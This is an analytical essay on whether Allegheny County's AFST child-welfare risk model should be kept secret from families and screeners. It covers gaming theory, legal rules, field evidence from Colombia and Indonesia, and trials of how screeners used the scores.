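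Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An investigator who knows that a family scored 20 may see an untidy kitchen as neglect. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county keeps scores from investigators to avoid biasing them. This is a sensible reason to withhold a score until the investigator has recorded her findings, but not afterward. It also doesn't apply to the weights, since she can't tell how this family scored from knowing how the model treats jail records in general.

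A high score could stigmatise a family long after it is issued. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services promises to reduce this risk by controlling access to scores and training staff to expect false positives. The risk of stigma is a reason to keep scores from people who don't need them, such as a teacher or a landlord. Telling a family its own score is unlikely to stigmatise it, though a parent might pass the number on to a relative or have to reveal it in a custody dispute.

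Trade secrecy protects a company's investment and can keep a formula from everyone outside the company, including the agency that pays for it. This protection does not depend on whether disclosure would make children less safe. Allegheny County does not rely on trade secrecy for the AFST.

Officials sometimes mix these reasons together. When they say they can't release a model's weights because people would game the model, they may be right about screeners, but that doesn't justify refusing the weights to a university. A researcher could pass the weights on to a screener, but Allegheny County has evidently accepted that risk.

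### The families' case

Parents in Allegheny County and their lawyers can't see the family's score. Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) quotes Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, who thinks families should have everything in their file. Some of her clients ask whether the system watches them because they used public assistance, and she can't tell them. Frank recalled that a judge once demanded a family's score and the county resisted, saying it didn't want the number to influence the proceedings.

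The best argument for giving parents access is that they know facts nobody else in the process knows. If the Data Warehouse has attached a stranger's jail record to a child's father, he is the person most likely to notice, but only if someone shows him what the model counted. The score alone would not help him much, so he would need a case-level explanation, or at least a list of the records behind the score.

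The county confirmed to the Associated Press that for more than two years a technical fault sometimes caused staff to see scores that were too high or too low. It says it has fixed the fault. Any family investigated because of a wrong score had no way of knowing this at the time.

Other parents want to know whether something about them raised their score. The Associated Press interviewed Andrew and Lauren Hackney, parents with developmental disabilities whose baby daughter went into foster care. They fear that the tool discriminated against them. The county's rules prevent them from learning their family's score or whether a disability-related feature raised it.

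Erin Dalton, the director of the county's Department of Human Services, opposes giving parents their scores because it might discourage them from seeking services they need. A mother who learns that the model uses mental health records might put off treatment. The published list of features already includes those records, but parents who never read technical appendices might still learn this from a letter about their score. Dalton could therefore be right that the letter would deter some of them. An explanation of their own score might reassure others, since some service records lower the score or leave it unchanged. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

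Dalton also argued that a case that goes to court has lawyers on both sides, a judge and evidence. That is a fair answer to parents who fear that a judge will remove a child because of a risk score, but not to those who object to the investigation itself. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that the initial decision about whether to investigate matters most, because contact with an investigator raises the chance of a removal.

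Bruce Noel, who oversees the county's call screeners, was torn about sharing scores because the tool is so complex. But the tool is hardly simpler for the screeners who have to act on its scores, and its complexity is a reason to explain a score carefully.

Officials in Douglas County, Colorado, however, told the Associated Press that they would share scores with families who asked. Larimer County, which was testing a similar tool in 2022, planned to share scores if it adopted the tool. Thad Paul, a manager there, said it would be unethical not to. Oregon did not share the scores from its statewide tool. If Larimer County carried out its plan, comparing how many parents sought services before and after they could see their scores would begin to test Dalton's worry.

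In New York, parents' lawyers get even less information. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing her office receives in discovery, the exchange of evidence before a hearing, suggests that an algorithm was involved, so a lawyer may not know there is a score to ask for.

### Policy choices that a list of features doesn't reveal

The ACLU's audit shows what outsiders can find once they have the weights and the data. Its main criticism is that the developers made policy decisions and presented them as technical ones. For instance, when the developers built Version 1, they had to set a cut-off for which candidate variables to keep, a choice they described as "rather arbitrary" in a footnote to their report.

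One such decision was to show a single score per household. When the auditors scored each child separately, similar shares of Black and other children received each score except 1 and 20. When they applied the high-risk protocol to whole households, it covered 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households. Household size did not explain the gap. The county had published that it displays the household's highest score, but a reader of the methodology report could not have calculated the resulting gap.

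Another decision was to use juvenile probation records. When the auditors retrained the model without them, the share of pairs of children that it ranked correctly fell only from 73.9 to 73.7 percent. Among households with a probation record, the share that the model labelled high-risk fell by over 10 percent. Such records appeared in 27 percent of referrals involving Black households and 9 percent of other referrals. The county could have dropped the data with almost no loss of accuracy, at least by the measure its developers optimised. The auditors call that measure imperfect, and because it averages over all children, it could hide a larger loss of accuracy among the few at greatest risk.

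The audit also objects to features that mark a person permanently, such as whether someone has ever been in the county jail, regardless of the charge or whether it led to a conviction. The audit slightly overstates this, because in Version 2 the jail record of a parent who is not an alleged perpetrator stops counting after three years. But the permanent flag for juvenile probation covers parents, so a mother's probation at 15 can still count when she is 40.

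The auditors say that the county made these choices without meaningful democratic oversight. The county did invite more than 30 stakeholder groups, including the courts and the ACLU, to open meetings about the project. But people at a meeting can't debate whether a difference of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy justifies using probation data unless someone has calculated that difference and presented it.

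The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023, but it had not responded when the audit came out. It did answer the Associated Press's questions about disability at about that time. In the AP story, carried by Fortune (2023), the county said it was unaware of any concerns about these variables from earlier evaluations or community feedback, and that it used them because they can help predict a removal. This does not explain why the county should accept the variables' effect on disabled parents. The AP also reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the county's use of the tool discriminated against disabled people. The county said it had not heard from the department.

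In 2017 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services defended the tool more generally, calling it "inherently more transparent" than the decisions it was meant to improve. This is partly right, because the auditors could remove the probation data and rerun the model, which nobody can do with a screener's views about probation. But a parent's lawyer can at least ask a supervisor under oath why she sent an investigator. If the answer is partly a score that the lawyer isn't allowed to see, the parent is worse off than before, no matter how much the ACLU knows about the model.

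### What the law requires

No U.S. federal statute specifically entitles a family to its child welfare risk score. The Social Science Research Council describes two 2025 state laws on human review. Virginia's requires some human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions, and Kentucky's makes the need for human review of public-sector algorithms depend on the risk. A human review requirement would change little in Allegheny County, where a human already makes the decision.

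Parents might instead rely on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to give people a fair chance to contest a decision before it takes away their liberty or property. Courts have applied it to undisclosed formulas with mixed results:

- In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho found that the state's method of setting care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities violated due process. The state had at first withheld the formula as a trade secret.
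- In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed teachers to take their claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the secret formula that rated their work. The parties then settled.
- In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits.

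Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, lost even though he couldn't see how the company weighed its factors. He could see his score, though, which Allegheny parents can't. The three cases also concerned a benefit, a job and a prison sentence, whereas an AFST score leads at most to an investigation. A parent would first have to persuade a court that an investigation takes away something the Constitution protects. None of the three rulings gives a call screener a right to know how her own tool works.

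Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record of each tool, covering its purpose, data and human oversight. The standard is mandatory for central government departments and some related bodies, but optional for local councils, which run child protection in England. Its exemptions broadly follow freedom of information law, so a body may leave out details that would help people game a tool, for example to evade a fraud check. The standard doesn't cover what a council tells its own social workers.

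The EU's Court of Justice ruled on secret scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the check had used personal data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

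That right applies to automated decisions, so an agency could reply that its supervisors make the decisions themselves. That reply might fail, because in 2023 the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. So a family's right to an explanation could depend on how closely staff follow the tool. National law can also restrict access to personal data, for instance to protect a child.

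The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with the people who operate a tool, but it may not cover child protection scoring. Most of the relevant duties apply to uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. That probably covers a model that decides which families get support, but a model like the AFST, which helps decide whom to investigate, fits less well. The list also includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, but a child welfare office is not usually a law enforcement authority.

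If a tool counts as high-risk, its provider must give the agency instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations and help staff interpret its output. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people that it is using the tool in decisions about them, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the tool's role. These duties do not yet bind agencies. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

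The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and guard against relying on it too readily. It doesn't require them to know the system's weights, so an agency could probably meet the standard while keeping the exact weights from its screeners. It would have more trouble if the screeners believed, as some staff in Allegheny County did, that the allegations they entered made no difference to the score.

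## Does keeping the model secret prevent gaming?

Allegheny County told its hotline staff little about the AFST in order to discourage gaming. Five premises support that decision:

1. Some workers want a different score from the one that honest entries would produce.
2. Those workers choose some of the inputs.
3. A worker who knows the model's weights can game it more easily.
4. Gaming makes decisions about children worse.
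5. Withholding the weights stops workers from learning them.

If all five are true, secrecy reduces gaming and improves decisions. An agency would still have to weigh that improvement against whatever its staff lose by not understanding the tool.

### Motive and opportunity

Some workers do want to change scores. The Wisconsin caseworkers wanted more money for foster parents, and some investigators in State A wanted to keep parents off a register. There is much less evidence of this from the AFST hotline, but even if gaming is rare there, an agency can reasonably take precautions against it. If Allegheny screeners had gamed only one GPS referral in 200, they would have gamed about 60 in 2017.

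Secrecy can also increase a screener's motive to game the model, because she is more likely to distrust a high score that nobody explains. If the software listed a father's jail record as the main reason, she might accept the score. But she might also decide that the model treats the father unfairly and become more willing to game it.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that algorithms offer less opportunity for gaming than governments and companies tend to claim. They divide scoring into three imperfect links. Recorded data stand in for the facts about a person, a formula turns those data into a predicted outcome, and the predicted outcome stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. In the AFST, jail records stand in for a father's actual history, the weights turn them into a predicted chance of removal, and removal stands in for harm.

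The person being scored can't influence which outcome the model is designed to predict. He can change his features, but usually only by changing his behavior. He could in principle falsify the data instead, but Cofone and Strandburg think this is unlikely in most settings, because he "has no part in collecting or recording the data" and would have to hack into a database.

A call screener does record data and can falsify an entry without hacking, so that reassurance doesn't apply to her. It still applies to most of a family's history in the AFST, which comes from databases she can't edit.

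Cofone and Strandburg also expect complexity to protect a model from gaming, because a gamer would often have to change several features in a coordinated way. Complexity helps less against a screener, who can change a dozen features at once by adding one adult to a referral, though some of those changes may move the score away from the result she wants.

### Strategic classification

There is a standard mathematical treatment of how people respond to a scoring rule that they know. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game in which a designer publishes a rule and applicants then decide whether to alter their data. The rule f gives each applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant whose true data are x can present different data y at a cost of c(x, y), and presents whichever version pays best:

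Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is worth 2 to an applicant. Applicants whom the rule would reject therefore alter their data only if they can get accepted at a cost below 2, and those it would accept anyway change nothing. The designer anticipates this when choosing f. She aims to classify as many applicants as possible correctly by their original data, though she sees only the altered version.

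In their opening example, children from homes with more books tend to do better at school, so a school could select pupils by the number of books at home, but parents could then fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants families with at least 101 books, each extra book costs a family 0.05, and admission is worth 2 to them. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, since 40 would cost as much as admission is worth. If the school sets the bar at 101, a family with only 62 books can buy 39 more and get in. If it sets the bar at 140, a family with 101 books can still get in by buying 39, but a family with 100 gives up. With the higher bar, the school can publish its rule and still admit exactly the families it wants, although some of them have to waste money on books.

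Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little. They write that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because information leaks and outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions. But they accept that a designer may sometimes need secrecy to classify people well.

Knowing a rule is also not enough to make people game it. The investigators in State A knew the items and definitions on their form, but 24 of the 35 still felt bound by the result. In the formula, their scruples would count as a very high cost. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that some people won't lie to an algorithm even when the lie is legal and harms nobody.

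### When secrecy hurts the designer

A cautious designer might combine the two defences by building a rule that allows for gaming and then keeping it secret. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that this can backfire. When the designer hides the rule f, applicants work out their own version of it, f̂, from decisions they have seen, and alter their data to satisfy f̂. The "price of opacity" is the difference this makes to the designer's error rate:

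price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Applicants who can't see the rule respond to their guess about it. If the rule misclassifies a larger share of them than it would if they responded to the real rule, the designer would have made fewer mistakes by publishing it.

Suppose the school keeps its bar of 140 books secret and families believe it is 130. Families with 130 to 139 books think they have enough and buy nothing, and those with 101 to 129 buy just enough to reach 130. The school rejects all of these families, although it wanted to admit them, because their guess was only 10 books too low. A guess of 150 would have done less damage. Families with 101 to 110 books would have given up because reaching 150 seemed too expensive, but the other qualified families would have bought more than they needed and got in.

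Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy raises the error rate whenever the share of applicants whose result changes because they guessed the rule wrong is more than twice the published rule's error rate. A changed result improves accuracy only if the published rule would have misclassified that applicant. If the published rule misclassifies 5 percent of applicants and secrecy changes the result for 12 percent, at most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections and at least 7 must be new errors, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

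Ghalme and colleagues also simulated the problem with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online lending platform. Each simulated applicant could alter six features, such as the number of credit inquiries, after seeing how the rule had classified a sample of other people. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and by about 4 points even when they saw 4,096 each. With few examples, the secret rule turned down roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have got a loan under a published one. The borrowers' features were real, but the formula generated their responses, so these figures show what rational applicants would do rather than what borrowers did. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced the designer's errors.

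### Why a call screener is not a loan applicant

These models fit the AFST poorly because the person altering the data is an employee, not the person being scored. Loan applicants all want the same result, but screeners want an investigation for some families and not for others, so the county can't offset their gaming by moving its threshold in one direction. Raising the threshold for the high-risk protocol from 18 to 19 to allow for inflated scores would make it easier for screeners to push a score below it.

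Raising the threshold would also take protection away from children in danger whose screeners are honest. In the school example, a family with 101 books can buy more to meet the higher threshold, but a child whose accurate score is 18 has no such option. Under the new threshold, the county would investigate that child's case by default only if the screener falsified an entry.

The price of opacity applies only partly here. It arises when a designer adjusts a model for expected gaming and people then game it in a different way. If Allegheny County hasn't adjusted its thresholds for gaming, it can't lose accuracy this way. But a screener who tries to game a secret model may still guess wrong about how it works, making the record less accurate and moving the score in the wrong direction.

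Some recent theory comes closer to a workplace by letting the designer check people's data. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), the designer chooses the probability p of catching a fake for each input that an applicant could fake. The designer also chooses how harshly to punish faking, which determines D, how much worse it is for the applicant to be caught than accepted. When costs rise in proportion to the size of a change, the total cost of faking an input is its ordinary cost plus p × D. The applicant fakes it only if that total is lower than both the cost of qualifying honestly and the value of acceptance.

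In their example, an applicant can fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2 or earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6, and D is 2. If the lender catches 5 percent of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes the statement. If the lender catches 40 percent, the expected cost rises to 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant knows the scoring rule in both cases, so knowing how a rule works need not lead to gaming if fakes are likely enough to be caught.

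In this model, the person who games the score is still the person being scored. A screener has no credential to earn, and her honest choices are to accept the score or argue openly for a different decision. But the basic comparison of the gain from gaming with the effort and risk still applies to her.

### How many tries does a secret cost?

A screener who doesn't know the weights can experiment, as several Allegheny workers did to learn about the tool. Suppose an honest first run gives a score of 17 and she wants an 18. She could falsely add any of five optional entries, but only one would raise the score enough, and she doesn't know which.

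A colleague who knows the weights picks the right entry and needs one try. The screener tests the entries one at a time in random order, removing each before she adds the next. She is equally likely to succeed on any of the five tries, so on average she needs:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3 tries

If a rerun takes two minutes, secrecy costs her four minutes. If the same entry works for similar families, she pays this only once, and she can tell her colleagues. The two extra runs also leave traces in the county's log, which adds a little to her risk. Otherwise secrecy hardly protects the score as long as reruns are free. It protects much more if the county limits them:

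| Tries allowed after the honest run | Chance of success without the weights | Chance of success with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Bambauer and Zarsky write that a designer who hides a model sometimes also has to stop people from testing it, or "pinging" it, to learn how it works. Allegheny County did not stop its staff from testing its tool this way.

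The example makes both workers' tasks too easy. In practice, perhaps none of the five entries would be enough, or two might work only in combination. An entry may also raise the score of a child other than the one whose score is on the screen. These complications slow trial and error, which favours secrecy, but they also make the task harder for the colleague who knows the weights. To calculate a score in advance, she would also need the family's value for each of the 126 features, which the screen doesn't show. She would probably rerun the tool too, so her advantage is smaller than the example's three tries against one.

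### What happened in Colombia

The best field evidence on disclosure comes from welfare programmes, where governments score households to decide who is poor enough for help. Governments nearly always publish the questions but keep the scoring formula secret. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula while the programme was running.

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover studied Colombia's "Census of the Poor", which ran from 1994 to 2003. Interviewers asked families about their housing, utilities, education and household members, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality conducted its own interviews and processed the answers.

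The data cover about 18 million people in towns and cities. Municipal officials learned the formula some time after July 1997. From then on, far more families scored just below the limit of 47 than just above it. Camacho and Conover also looked for municipalities where many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these suspicious families, 97 percent scored below 47, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. Those percentages are less striking than they look, because the census concentrated on poor neighbourhoods, where many honest scores would also fall below 47.

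The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers. This suggests that whoever manipulated the system had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score, much as a screener would have to do with the AFST. In a few municipalities, someone instead entered scores of zero, which no set of answers could produce.

Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. Separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no break at 47. The balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed about the same, so officials had not simply become better at finding poor families. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, as expected if politicians were trading eligibility for votes. It also seemed to be smaller in places that had more newspaper readers and more community organisations,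 which may have made cheating riskier.

This case is much closer to child welfare than a loan application is, because officials were entering data about other people. It is also the strongest evidence that knowing a formula makes gaming easier. Staff may even have been able to test answers on the program before 1997. If so, trial and error was not enough to produce the break, which counts against the rerun example.

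But nobody randomised the disclosure, and officials' motive for manipulating scores changed during the same years. At first many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify, and mayors held more interviews around elections. Once people understood that they needed a score of 47 or less, officials had a new reason to give them one. Some of the break may therefore have come from voters learning about the limit rather than officials learning the formula. Colombian mayors also stood to win votes, whereas a screener gains nothing comparable by moving a family from 17 to 18.

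### Guessing at a secret formula in Indonesia

Indonesia kept its formula secret, but some people still seem to have changed their answers. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in the country's 2015 poverty census, which reached 25 million households. The government randomly assigned the 34 provinces to different versions of the census. Each version asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and about either SIM cards or a modern toilet.

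About six months later, a separate national survey asked more than 250,000 households about all four. In provinces where the census had asked about flat-screen televisions, households were 15 percent less likely to report owning one. Retailers' sales figures showed no matching fall, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96 percent of the drop came from households not reporting televisions they owned. A year later the difference had disappeared, and the other three questions had no detectable effect at any point.

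The secret formula didn't use the television question. The survey in which people misreported also had no role in deciding who got benefits. People had apparently seen the question, guessed that the answer would count against them, and given a false answer that gained them nothing. A child welfare worker who can see the software's input fields could make the same mistake, and the false entry would stay in the family's file.

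None of the provinces received the formula, so the experiment can't show how much more people would have misreported if they had known it. A defender of secrecy could fairly say that a short-lived effect on only one of four questions is a good result for a census this large. Households also had little chance to learn how their answers affected their scores, because the census took place only every three or four years and they were never shown a score, whereas a screener sees one within the hour.

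*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya that tested decision rules built to withstand manipulation even when people know them. These rules did better than rules built in the standard way. As in Indonesia, the people being scored were the ones who could manipulate the data.

### Does gaming make decisions worse?

Strategic classification counts every successful change to the data as a threat to accuracy. Cofone and Strandburg disagree, because a false input can cancel out a flaw in the algorithm. They imagine a parole algorithm that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again, although the parole board wants to know whether she will be violent. A prisoner with a drug addiction is likely to be arrested again for a drug offence but unlikely to hurt anyone. If she lies about the addiction and gets parole, the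 board has made the decision it would have wanted to make.

The AFST has a similar gap between removal and harm. A screener who knows that a family's high score reflects an old problem may therefore improve the decision by hiding it. How often she would have to be right depends on the costs. Suppose a needless investigation does 1 unit of harm and a failure to investigate a child in danger does 9. If a screener secretly lowers a score and the county drops the case, she saves 1 unit when she is right and causes 9 when she is wrong. With q as her chance of being right, she does more good than harm only if:

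q × 1 > (1 − q) × 9

This means she must be right more than 90 percent of the time. If she raises a score and so triggers an investigation, she needs to be right only 10 percent of the time. The figures are invented, but an agency that thinks this way has more reason to worry about entries that lower scores. Needless investigations also do real harm, though, and a low bar for triggering them could lead to many.

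This sum leaves out the harm gaming does to others. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that successful gamers gain at the expense of people who don't game. If a hotline's investigators can visit only so many families, a screener who pushes one family over the threshold may delay a visit to another whose screener recorded the case honestly. So gaming probably makes decisions worse on balance, though less often than a count of false entries would suggest.

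### Who learns the secret anyway?

Allegheny workers figured out on their own whether several inputs raised or lowered the score, but some still believed that the allegation type had no effect. A screener who believes this has no reason to pick a milder allegation to lower the score. This is probably the best evidence that withholding model details prevented some gaming, though the belief may date from Version 1, in which case it would have faded as workers saw more scores.

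People who care enough about a secret formula often work it out together. Ghalme and colleagues mention a project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, Germany's secret credit score. Hotline workers can share what they know far more easily because they work together.

Secrecy also works least well against the people with the strongest motive to game a system. Bambauer and Zarsky describe guidelines that told US police to look out for drivers with a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags and an air freshener, because drug couriers often have them. A large drug ring can learn such rules from its drivers' encounters with the police and tell the drivers to add keys and throw away the bags, but an innocent driver has no such source of information. In a child welfare agency, the workers most determined to change scores are the most likely to rerun the tool, compare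 notes or ask for the weights, while workers who would never falsify an entry may not learn how the tool works.

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that an agency should consider separately each thing that it might disclose. They recommend publishing the features in many cases while withholding the weights, as banks and credit bureaus do. They also note that people don't need to be told about factors of obvious relevance. Few screeners would be surprised to learn that a long history of referrals raises the score. Applied to the AFST, their approach gives something like this:

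| Information | How it could help a screener game the tool | Can she find it out anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts | It couldn't, because she can't change it | Yes, from published documents |
| The list of features | It shows which entries might matter | Yes, from published documents |
| The thresholds | They show how far the score has to move | Yes, from published documents |
| Whether a weight is positive or negative | It shows whether to add an entry or leave it out | Often, by rerunning the tool |
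| The size of a weight | It suggests whether a change will be enough | Roughly, by rerunning the tool |
| A case-level explanation | It points to the entry behind a high score | Partly, by rerunning the tool without that entry |

Secrecy is most likely to prevent gaming if it covers the weights on people, roles and allegation types, and if screeners can't easily estimate those weights. To make estimating them harder, Allegheny County would have to restrict reruns of the tool, but screeners need reruns to correct honest mistakes.

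## Do workers decide worse when they are told little about the model?

Withholding a model's details may stop screeners from gaming it, but it can also leave honest screeners unsure how to use the score. A screener who doesn't know whether the score already reflects the current allegation may count that allegation twice or not at all. No trial in child welfare seems to have tested whether giving workers more detail about a model changes what happens to children. The strongest study instead compares workers who had a score with workers who had none.

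### A trial of scores without reasons

For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. In every case, a team of about five workers heard the allegation, looked up the family's history and opened the tool. The tool showed scores for a random half of households and none for the rest. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams didn't have to consult the scores, but their notes record a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available.

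These workers knew what data their model used and what it predicted, but got no reasons for a particular child's score. Before the trial, the county also trained them not to decide on the score alone. In one example, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would score low, yet state law requires an investigation. In another, a child with a long history would score high, but the team shouldn't investigate if the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect.

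Children whose teams could see the scores went on to have 21 percent fewer injury-related hospital visits, or about 132 per 1,000 children compared with 166. If the tool had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also improved slightly, and chance alone would produce a difference that large just under 5 percent of the time. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds in advance, but had not decided how to combine them.

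Teams with scores investigated about as many families as teams without them, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent without scores. Teams with scores also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes a little more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score summed up the family's history, so workers could focus more on the current allegation. If they are right, a score can help workers even when nobody explains it to them.

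Still, neither group received reasons for a score, so the trial can't show whether reasons would help. Grimon and Mills also partly credit the workers' clear understanding of what the model left out. The model ignored the current allegation, so teams knew they had to weigh it themselves. Some Allegheny screeners, by contrast, wrongly believed that the allegation type had no effect on the AFST. An agency that tells its staff almost nothing about its model can't assume it would get the same results.

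Vaithianathan's research centre built the Colorado tool and supplied the random assignments, and she and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes the trial. The hospital data came from the state's hospital association, which did not help build the tool.

### A similar tool with less effect

Haim and Vaithianathan found a much smaller effect in the western county where the software could show scores only at morning meetings. The supervisor leading a meeting saw a number from 1 to 20, a colour and a label from "very low" to "very high", but no reasons. In their fullest statistical model, teams that used the tool were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate low-risk referrals. But supervisors chose when to open the tool, and may have opened it for unusual cases. When the study compared referrals by whether the tool was available, instead of whether teams used it,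 the drop was only about 4 points.

The study had 129,479 records, but the 9-point estimate uses only 6,845 of them. The study is also inconsistent about its method. One passage describes comparing the gap between morning and afternoon meetings before and after the launch, but another says unreliable timestamps made this impossible. If the second passage is right, the estimates depend on morning and afternoon referrals being alike, but the two groups differed somewhat in who made the report and what it alleged.

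Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the effects faded, although supervisors opened the tool more often over time. They don't give separate estimates for the early and late months. They suggest that staff had either absorbed the tool's predictions into their own judgement or learned to disregard them. A worker who never finds out why a score is high may also lose interest in it, but they didn't test this.

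The colour itself may have affected decisions. Teams investigated referrals just above the line between orange and red more often than those just below it, although the predicted risk was almost the same. At most of the other boundaries, the colour made no clear difference. An agency that gives workers no reasons for a score can still influence them through its choice of colours and labels.

### When the AFST was wrong

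A software fault in Allegheny County created an accidental test of whether screeners could work around bad scores. The AFST sometimes read a feature as zero when it wasn't, so that a family with several past referrals might appear to have none. Most of the resulting errors were small, and screeners didn't know about the fault. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores for referrals up to December 2017 and compared them with what screeners had seen:

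| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | Either | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | No such label | 57% |

Staff were about twice as likely to investigate when a middling score was too low. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of those families, compared with 15 percent of the other families they investigated in the same score range. Staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high, and still investigated most of the families that had wrongly received the "mandatory" label.

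Screeners did this without any explanation of the model, but they had the family's records open in another system, where the past referrals still appeared. A screener could read the file and decide that the family needed a visit without noticing that the score was wrong. The result is therefore better evidence for giving workers the underlying records than for withholding an explanation of the model.

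De-Arteaga and her co-authors think that an explanation could have helped or hurt. A screen that listed "past referrals: 0" for a family with a long record would have looked odd, and someone might have reported it. But a neat list might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the file. The fault lasted until February 2019. Screeners had noticed scores that seemed inaccurate, but it is much harder to investigate a complaint that a 9 feels too low than one about a wrong zero.

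### New staff and old training

De-Arteaga and her co-authors wondered whether screeners had coped with the fault because they had learned the job before the tool launched. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with records from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and at least 300 after it, with 16 junior screeners, who started after the launch, and 49 temporary screeners.

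The senior screeners sent more referrals for investigation at every score, even after the analysis adjusted for differences between the referrals. The less experienced screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. But the study found no evidence that senior screeners compensated better for wrong scores, though with so few regular screeners it could have missed a real difference. It also doesn't show whose decisions were better, since following a score closely is sensible when the score is right and the screener has nothing to add. Chouldechova, who worked on both studies of the fault, has published research with the AFST's developers.

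The workers who rely on the score most missed the county's training session before the launch, though the county may have trained them separately. In the county's 2017 survey, 89 percent of respondents said they understood the data sources, but Kawakami and colleagues later met experienced workers who were unsure what went into the score.

Both findings can be true, since a person can know that the model uses county jail records without knowing how those records affect the score. But neither the survey nor the interviews show that screeners who knew less made worse decisions.

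### Racial disparities

Workers may need to understand a model to disagree with it well. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022; the lead author is a different Cheng) compared what Allegheny staff decided with what the AFST would have decided alone. The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the comparison assumed that it would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more.

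| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the AFST | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the AFST | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The AFST alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Staff screened out 22 percent of all the Black children in the data against the AFST's implied advice, but the published rates imply that they also screened in another 13 percent against it. They therefore did not get the smaller gap by simply closing referrals about Black children. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. These interviews appear to be with the same 13 people whom Kawakami and colleagues met, so they don't add evidence from a second group of workers.

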